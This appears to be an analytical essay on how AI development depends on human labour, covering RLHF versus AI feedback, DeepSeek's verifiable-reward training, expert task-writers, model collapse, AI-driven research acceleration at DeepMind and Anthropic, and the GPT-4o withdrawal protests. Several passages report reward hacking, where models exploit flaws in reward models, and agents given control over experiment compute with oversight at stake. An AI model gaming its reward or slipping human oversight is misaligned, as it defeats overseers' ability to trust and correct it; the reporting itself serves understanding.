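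Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained small models in the same way twice, once with human preference labels and once with labels from a larger model, and had people judge the results. For summaries, the judges preferred the model trained on AI labels to an untreated baseline 71 per cent of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73 per cent. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. The difference between AI and human labels was not statistically significant in either task. The judges rated 88 per cent of the AI-label model's answers harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-label model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

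They also found that combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone. This may not apply to other kinds of work, because the tasks were short and familiar, and both kinds of label gave much the same information. If it did hold generally, a company would have good reason to drop the more expensive source, as the example of plants with overlapping root partners suggested.

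On other tasks, human and AI raters make different kinds of mistake. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, but disagreements of this sort largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A bias doesn't cancel out, because an AI rater makes the same mistake every time. Lee and colleagues, for example, noticed that their AI raters' choices depended on which answer came first, so they could fix this by asking twice with the order reversed. A developer can't fix a bias nobody has spotted, and one of the few ways to spot it is to use people outside the system.

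Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. The same review describes work in which AI feedback made answers less harmful but sometimes less correct, so the researchers returned to a mixture of human and AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives bias and overconfidence in the AI judge as the reason many systems still have some human supervision. Such a mixture could last because human feedback does something AI feedback can't, though it needn't employ many people.

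### Answers a program can check

For some questions, nobody has to say which answer they prefer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on maths, programming and logic problems with known solutions or tests. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code to see whether it passed the tests, and gave a reward for being right plus another for the proper format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

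advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the proper format, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. DeepSeek had already made a chat model, V3, from the same base model in the conventional way, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so the two can be roughly compared. The table also includes R1, which DeepSeek built later.

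| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, per cent solved | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human entrants | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval, per cent of instructions followed | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate on open-ended requests, per cent | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did far better on tasks the program could check, but far worse on other tasks. It was worse at following instructions than even the base model, which scored 58.6. The two training runs also differed in other ways, including how much R1-Zero practised long reasoning, so this is not a controlled trial of raters. Still, the pattern is hard to explain except by what each run rewarded.

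Checking has another advantage over rating besides cost, because a program that compares two numbers is much harder to fool than a reward model. A model in training can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model and get high scores for answers that aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with its reward model for helpfulness, when the scores rose while performance in programming contests fell. It therefore used no reward model for the reasoning problems.

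People had still written most of what R1-Zero learned from. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on a little of what OpenAI's raters preferred. DeepSeek's 26,000 maths questions were exam and competition problems with known answers. For programming problems without public tests, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate them, and the company kept the tests that correct solutions passed and wrong ones failed. The checkers thus relied on work that people had finished long before and for other reasons, so nobody had to pay them for it again and they could not withhold it.

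R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek brought back human annotators for R1. They rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model imitated their rewriting to produce more, and people checked the result. DeepSeek also trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, each of which V3 had compared four times. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use made reward hacking more likely. R1's training therefore used a program to check its maths, another AI to judge its helpfulness, and people to set its style.

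DeepSeek's experience fits the prediction that dependence on a kind of labour ends for good only where a substitute works. The company dropped human raters and continued without them where a program could check the model's work. For other work, it found within the same project that it needed another AI or people again. This is only modest support for the prediction because R1-Zero was an experiment to see how far a model would get without human examples. A company that had dismissed its annotators to save money would be a harder test.

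### From marking answers to writing the tests

Some companies laid off annotators in 2025. In September, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 generalist annotators, roughly a third of the team that taught its Grok model, while promising to increase its number of specialists tenfold. The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's AI, had laid off more than 200 people.

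Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that recruiting platforms offer professionals $100 an hour or more to train AI models. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Mercor, the best known of these platforms, says about 30,000 professionals work on it each week.

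*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the reason for the change. Ordinary ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer could test the code by running it. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed lists of what good work would include. An AI grader can then apply each list to any number of answers.

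This can make the same amount of human work cover many more answers. A rater who compares two answers has judged only those two, while a lawyer who spends the same time listing the requirements for a good contract may have supplied the standard for thousands of attempts. The process still depends on human judgement, but the number of answers no longer determines how much of it a company has to buy.

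Companies also pay people to build training environments, where models practise tasks. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region and a grader that checks the table. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, collected views from 18 people in this business. Several put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product like Slack. Firms that once sold human labels now sell environments too. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells only environments, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

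The AI companies' total spending is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that spending is tens of millions of dollars a year and likely to grow three to five times into 2026, still well short of $1 billion. The lower figure may be more accurate, since companies don't always spend the budgets they discuss. For human-made data of all kinds, Lu (2025) cites TIME for a figure of about $1 billion a year at each major laboratory, in a recruiting company's blog post titled *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*.

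Spending has clearly grown since OpenAI hired its 40 contractors, but hours of work may not have. A laboratory that spent $1 billion entirely on wages could employ about 33,000 people full time at $15 an hour, or 5,000 at $100 an hour. Nobody publishes the hours, so total human labour may have fallen. The evidence supports the view that the work moved to people with scarcer skills and that companies paid more for it overall. They would have paid less if human judgement had simply become unnecessary.

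The quality of human work is another worry. The fertilised clover plots suggested that when a substitute is easy to get, the original partners get worse before they disappear. One researcher whom Barber and Denain consulted said it was hard to be sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work, and several others thought the main difficulty was keeping up quality while producing more tasks. These complaints are not measurements, and headcounts would not reveal any loss of quality, because an expert who pastes in a chatbot's answer is still on the payroll.

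### When models learn from model output

If contractors and websites supply more and more machine-made text, future models will learn from their predecessors' output whether developers intend it or not. Shumailov and colleagues tested the effects of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The rarer kinds of content disappeared first, and later generations wrote nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

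The experiment discarded the human text after the first round, which developers would have little reason to do. When the researchers kept a tenth of it in every round, the damage was much smaller. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that each generation would need fresh human writing, which would keep people a chokepoint indefinitely.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined the more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024. They let each generation's output pile up alongside the original data instead of replacing it, and performance stayed roughly stable in several kinds of model. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could prove why. Call the error from one round of training e. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n × e. If the data accumulate, round n's output is only one part in n of the pile, and the total error is

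e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64e. After ten rounds the error is ten times e in the first case and about one and a half times e in the second.

Training on another model's output, if it is filtered, can even work better than trial and error alone. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples, keeping only correct answers for the reasoning problems, and trained smaller models on them. One of these solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems, while a model of the same size trained only by trial and error solved 47 per cent. The filter adds information the model didn't have, namely which of its answers were right, and Shumailov's models were trained without such a filter.

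The danger of model collapse therefore gives human writers much less leverage than it seems to. A developer that already has a large store of human text can keep it at almost no cost, without further work from its writers. Developers still need fresh writing about whatever has changed since, such as new laws, events and slang. People who could supply reliable human accounts of those changes might be able to sell them, but a general refusal to write for the web would not make later models collapse.

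### How much bargaining power raters ever had

OpenAI's own tests suggest that individual raters had very little bargaining power, even when the method could not work without raters. Ouyang and colleagues had a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, judge InstructGPT, and they preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the first group had. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the missing group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from. The researchers wanted this result because the model was meant to please more than 40 people. For the raters, it meant that almost any of them could leave with little effect on the model, so they were competing with one another even though OpenAI needed raters.

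The raters' work also kept its value after they left, because the company could go on using the labels and the reward model for a while. A strike would have to last until those were out of date to have much effect, whereas a milkers' strike cuts off the milk by the next morning. Google's AI kept answering questions after the GlobalLogic lay-offs, which came during a dispute over pay and conditions.

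Experts are scarcer and better paid, but their terms of work do not suggest much bargaining power. 凤凰网 describes the case of Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her content-marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project writing model answers and marking criteria. Her contract required monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose AI she was training. The project paused two days after she began, and a supervisor soon announced that it was over. When another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing, she took it and worked until she had to sleep. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many workers in similar positions: professionals facing lay-offs, underemployed writers, and new graduates with advanced degrees and few job offers. AI companies want their skills, but these workers have poor alternatives if they refuse, and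 Mohseni's model predicts that such people will get a bad deal.

Task-writers might earn more if they bargained together. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a company spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. If a task costs $1,000 to write, doubling its price would raise the total from $3,400 to $4,400, an increase of less than a third, and a company in a hurry would probably pay. But the task-writers work from home, under contracts that stop them knowing who the customer is, and most have never met one another. The firms that assemble them control the pool of workers, and have collected much of the advantage instead. One founder told Barber and Denain that the value of the big data companies was that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project quickly. Mercor, one of these firms, reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025.

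Raters also had little say over what models learned. OpenAI's contractors used their own judgement, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of those contractors and the researchers rather than human values in general. But the researchers chose the contractors, wrote their instructions and decided what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Anthropic's raters favoured evasive answers until the company told them not to. Both companies needed their raters' work, but the raters could not halt or redirect the training.

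Replacing human raters may have made outside control a little easier. Bai and colleagues point out that 16 principles are short enough for anyone to read, whereas nobody can understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. They chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and thought a wider group should write future versions. A regulator could demand to see such a list or require changes to it, but would also have to test whether the feedback model applied the principles as written.

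## Research staff at Google DeepMind and the agents working beside them

Researchers decide what the next model should be, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI companies may depend on them for longer than on the raters who rank chatbot replies, because researchers' judgement takes years to acquire. But the companies have already handed much of the programming to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one.

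Experts disagree about what this means. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' summary of a workshop on the subject, describes two views. Some observers think AI's growing part in research shows that full automation is coming, perhaps with an acceleration too rapid for people to follow or control. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already had. Both sides expect figures for AI-written code to rise, so those figures can't show which view is right. It would help more to know whether research is getting faster. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published evidence on both AI-written code and the speed of research.

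### What DeepMind counted

Google released Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, with the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI writes more than three-quarters of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But a person still had to guide the agent repeatedly or contribute something in about 88 per cent of changes. Agents reportedly made the other 11.9 per cent alone, up from 7.5 per cent in April.

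In five months, the share of changes that AI mostly wrote doubled, while the share that needed a person fell by less than five percentage points. Staff largely stopped writing the code but still directed the work, much as raters moved from marking answers to writing the criteria for marking them.

The share of changes that agents make alone is a poor guide to when they will need no help. It would reach 100% in a little over eight years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, but in just under two if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is closer, or whether the last tenth of the work will take longer to automate than all the rest.

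DeepMind also used a test of 74 research-engineering tasks. Such a test shows whether a model can finish a job that somebody has already defined and knows how to grade. A model could pass all 74 without speeding up the laboratory's research if engineering wasn't the bottleneck.

DeepMind tracks the pace of progress from model to model with an internal capability index. The index had kept rising at a steady rate, and DeepMind concluded that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model, so agents could still be doing some steps much faster. DeepMind also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

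Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and more organisational investment. Those causes can easily explain one high score. A laboratory that trains a model with unusually large amounts of compute should get a better model even if its researchers work exactly as before. A company can get a similar boost by moving its best people and machines onto one project, though not every year. If agents were speeding up the research, the index should keep rising further above its earlier trend in later models, and a single model can't show that. The explanation is still DeepMind's own judgement. It plays down the agents' contribution, but they might have helped staff make good use of the extra compute, so the causes may overlap.

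### Two accounts from one laboratory

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on its podcast that agents now control part of the laboratory's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The agents choose the experiments and manage the budget. DeepMind has not said how much compute this involves. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases.

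These statements are partly about different things. DeepMind's October finding concerned acceleration, which is a change in the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was describing AI's contribution to that progress. Agents could be doing a great deal of the work without progress speeding up, because researchers generally find the easy improvements first and a laboratory may need more and more help just to keep its old pace.

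Release dates also don't measure capability. The four Gemini 4 models Google released between 13 October and 18 November differ in how they balance speed and depth. Agents that tune settings and find bugs might help Google release such variants sooner without improving the best one. DeepMind's code figures also end in September, before any of the four came out.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on Argon. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with a run of models that began with Argon, whereas DeepMind had attributed Argon's high score to compute and organisation. All of these may have contributed, but if self-improvement was a major cause of the high score, DeepMind left it out of its explanation. The setting may have influenced both statements. A company that reports acceleration in a safety report may have to add safeguards. The head of a laboratory has a strong incentive to tell a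 financial newspaper that progress is speeding up when the parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year.

The October finding deserves more weight on pace because it is based on a measurement. Kavukcuoglu does not say that the loop runs by itself either, and he promises continued human oversight, according to Faisal's article on the interview, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

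### Why writing most of the code may not speed up research much

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and people have to do 20 days of it. AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, in 8 days. The cycle now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the 20 human days would remain, and the cycle could never run more than five times faster. In general,

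speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

where h is the share of the original time that only people can supply and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

The limit is lower if AI speeds up only the programming. Suppose writing code took 30 of the 100 days, and the rest went to planning, waiting for training runs and arguing about what the results meant. If agents wrote all the code ten times faster, the cycle would still take 73 days, a speed-up of less than 1.4 times. A laboratory could therefore have AI write all its code and still do research only slightly faster.

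DeepMind's 88 per cent is a share of code changes, not of time, so it can't be used as a value for h. A change may be anything from a spelling correction to a redesign of how a model trains. If the changes that agents make alone would each have taken a person ten minutes, and the others three hours each, then agents working alone have saved less than 1 per cent of the programming time. But a person may have spent only a minute guiding most of the changes in the 88 per cent. The true human share of the cycle could therefore be well above or below the fifth in the example.

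That share can also grow as agents produce more, because someone has to check their work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how three Google employees left Argon to look for ways to speed up a software kit that Google publishes for building agents. After 11 hours, two of its optimisations were good enough to ship, one of which cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40 per cent. Reviewers rejected another four, even though the project has nearly 17,000 automated tests that can catch broken code. If Argon had produced sixty proposals instead of six, the reviewers would have had ten times as much to read.

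Code output can grow faster than overall progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Yet in April it had estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress by well under a factor of two, with the gains concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Some of the extra code is probably wordier, and some of it does things nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

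Applying Amdahl's law here assumes that the research cycle keeps the same steps. If experiments become cheap enough, a laboratory may test all fifty of its ideas instead of debating which to test. This would be abandonment rather than partner switching, because h would fall once the laboratory no longer needed to choose, even if no AI had learned to choose as well as the researchers did.

### Anthropic's index speeds up

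The best evidence of a whole laboratory accelerating comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to interview about 15 employees and examine internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on one scale even if they took different tests.

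METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

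Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models, and not the unreleased ones, could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on as before. In documents published with earlier models, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up as at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result also fits what OpenAI has been saying, though a company's statements about itself are weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

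METR's staff guess that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and think other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they are confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. This is hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, on which AI does best.

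The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. After reading that version, METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

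Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI has already sped up AI research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers' own work far more than twice as fast.

Models improve as developers train them with more compute and researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. Suppose each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for overall growth to double, since half of three plus half of one is two. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the improvement in methods rises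 only with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's rough guess is that labour would currently have to speed up ten times.

This is hard to reconcile with people doing a large share of the work. By Amdahl's law, research labour can't go ten times faster unless the part that only people can do was less than a tenth of the original work. If Cotra is right, people at Anthropic already do less than a fifth of the cycle at their old speed. Alternatively, AI may have contributed less to the acceleration than METR's staff think.

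Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI speeds up their own work about twelvefold, close to Cotra's guess, but people are poor judges of this. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

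Controlled experiments are getting harder to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to do any of the work without AI, so the results probably leave out the people who benefit most from it. Those who do take part may run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

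One way around this is to compare two AI models and leave out the group without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for adapting a language model. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain over a model from the same year, but the study was a pilot with a single task, chosen in advance, and the result could be measured by timing the script.

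### When labour is plentiful and compute is not

A researcher who has an idea but no free machines has to wait. So the value of automated research labour depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists usually write this as

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

where Y is the rate at which methods improve, L is research labour from people and AI together, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ per cent less compute per unit of labour.

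When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to L^a × C^(1−a). When it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can compensate for a fixed supply of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and the fixed supply eventually stops progress from getting any faster. With a labour weight of 0.55 and no increase in compute, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Upper limit |
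|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | none |

The results differ by a factor of about two and a half when labour increases tenfold, and by a factor of sixteen when it increases a hundredfold. A laboratory in the early stages of automation might therefore see little sign of which case applied.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the laboratories' mix of compute and researchers changed as the relative cost of the two changed, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, C is the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers and the laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, so the estimate of σ is well above 1. In the second, C is the number of experiments near the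 size of the latest models that this compute could run. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The laboratories did not replace experiments with researchers in proportion, so the estimate of σ is close to zero.

Which version is better depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can work out a new method on a small model with little compute, and the second is closer if they have to test it near full size. Both probably happen, for different kinds of idea. The data cover only four companies, during years when investors were paying for more staff and more chips at once, and they end before agents did much of the research.

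Anthropic's acceleration doesn't settle the matter, because the company may also have increased its experimental compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had good reason to, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. The paper's version of the formula sets σ to 1 and the exponents to 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45 per cent of the gain. If compute stays fixed, labour has to rise to about three and a half times its original level to double progress. Counting the likely growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 per cent.

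The two figures measure slightly different things. If the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was an indirect cause of that part too. But the extra labour needed machines that someone had to buy, which matters to anyone who wants to slow the process. Tadepalli concludes that this favours regulating research compute. The case weakens as the elasticity σ rises. If σ is well above 1, a laboratory short of chips could get round much of the restriction by having its agents think harder about fewer experiments.

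A human researcher adds labour without using much compute, but ten thousand agents may occupy chips that could have run experiments. An automated laboratory therefore has to divide its compute between running agents and running experiments, and a cut in compute leaves less for both.

### The decisions that people still make

DeepMind has begun to let agents make some of the decisions about how to divide the budget. This seems to matter more for human control than the percentage of code written by AI, because a manager who no longer knows what the machines are running has lost a way to stop it. For now the agents' control is limited, since people set the overall budget and presumably can take it back. Faisal also reports that DeepMind keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people, though how much protection that gives depends on whether anyone has time to read it.

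Choosing an experiment is also a smaller decision than choosing a problem. People at DeepMind decided to build the next Gemini model and what it should be good at, and the agents work towards that aim. An agent can try a hundred settings and keep the best. Deciding whether the company should work on something else is much harder, and no program can score the answer.

Agents now supply mainly engineering, while staff supply most of the judgement. Because that judgement is scarce, people may go on judging results for some time, and staff may have some leverage over their employers, as OpenAI's researchers showed in 2023. But people learn to judge experiments partly by doing them. A new researcher who has only supervised agents may not notice when a result is too good to be true. Some programmers already refuse to work without AI, which suggests that few researchers will choose to get the practice.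 If so, the quality of human review could fall even while DeepMind continues to record a person's involvement in most of its changes.

Approving a release is different because it needs hardly any labour. A handful of executives could keep that power after agents had taken over all the research, provided they could still understand what they were approving. But a release decision mostly controls who outside the company can use a model. AI companies use their strongest models internally first, so a model that the executives refuse to release may already have been used for months to build its successor. To prevent this, some proposals would impose a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

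## The return of GPT-4o and the human part in copying models

A company can withdraw a model as easily as it releases one, by removing it from the menu and giving the machines other work. It can restore the model within days because it still has the weights. Making copies takes no raters and hardly any research, but somebody still has to supply and pay for the machines, hold the accounts, fix faults and decide that the model is worth keeping. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of its most popular models, in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Users protested both times, but OpenAI restored the model only after the first withdrawal.

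### Two withdrawals

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some people cancelled their subscriptions.

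Altman said that weekend that GPT-4o would return, and it was back by Tuesday 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Only paying customers could select it, and Altman said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep old models, according to Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any later removal. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model midway, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

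On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, although Wu found that posts under the protest's hashtag, #keep4o, peaked around the retirement, well after the successful protest in August.

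The 0.1 per cent figure understates demand. It seems to be a share of all users, including people with free accounts, who could not have chosen GPT-4o since August. The service had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent still meant hundreds of thousands of people. But to the company, they were a small group asking it to maintain a separate product.

Programmers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use its models. OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT on 17 February. When Wu wrote in August 2026, the latest fixed version available was from November 2024. Anyone willing to pay and set up the software could therefore still use an older GPT-4o, but the version most of the protesters had talked to was gone.

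### What the users asked for

Affection was the most common theme of the August protest, but some people had practical reasons. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August and found that about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model and about 13 per cent expressed dependence on it for work. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The study can show only that language about lost choice and language about rights tended to occur together, and the posts came from 381 accounts.

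Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 27,600 of them contained a specific demand. In 46 per cent of these, the poster wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects, and in 42 per cent the poster wanted GPT-4o kept or restored. About 20 per cent included a demand for more control over which model people used. In fewer than 4 per cent, the poster asked for a way to preserve the model long term or run it independently, such as publishing its weights.

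These percentages are approximate. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, and has so far published checks only for the step that classified users' reasons. There, one person recoded 200 posts and agreed moderately well with the AI models. People who post under a hashtag calling for a model's return are also unlikely to be typical of its users, and the people in this sample averaged about ten posts each.

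Few of these users were looking for another supplier. About 2 per cent of the readable posts were mainly about alternatives, and 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason said that nothing else was equivalent. OpenAI regarded GPT-5 as a better version of the same service, but many of these users thought it was a different one.

This is the root-fungus problem with the roles reversed, since here people were losing the AI. Plants seldom do without their fungi for long unless something replaces the fungi. GPT-5 was a poor replacement for what these users valued in GPT-4o, and the first withdrawal lasted five days. OpenAI then made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and the second withdrawal lasted. The parallel is suggestive, but it relies on OpenAI's account of why people moved. Many may have moved simply because GPT-4o was no longer the default, and the people still protesting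 in February had not accepted the replacement.

### Being liked and doing good

In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, people restore a failed system that has served them well, and customers did roughly the same for GPT-4o in August. They could withhold money and embarrass OpenAI in public, but they could not run the model themselves because only OpenAI had the weights. The users therefore had some leverage over the model's survival without being a control point, and they lost that leverage once most customers had moved to something else.

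Cost also affected which models came back, and a model that is cheap to run needs less support from users to be restored. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that GPT-4.5, another older model, stayed restricted to the expensive Pro plan because it used so much computing.

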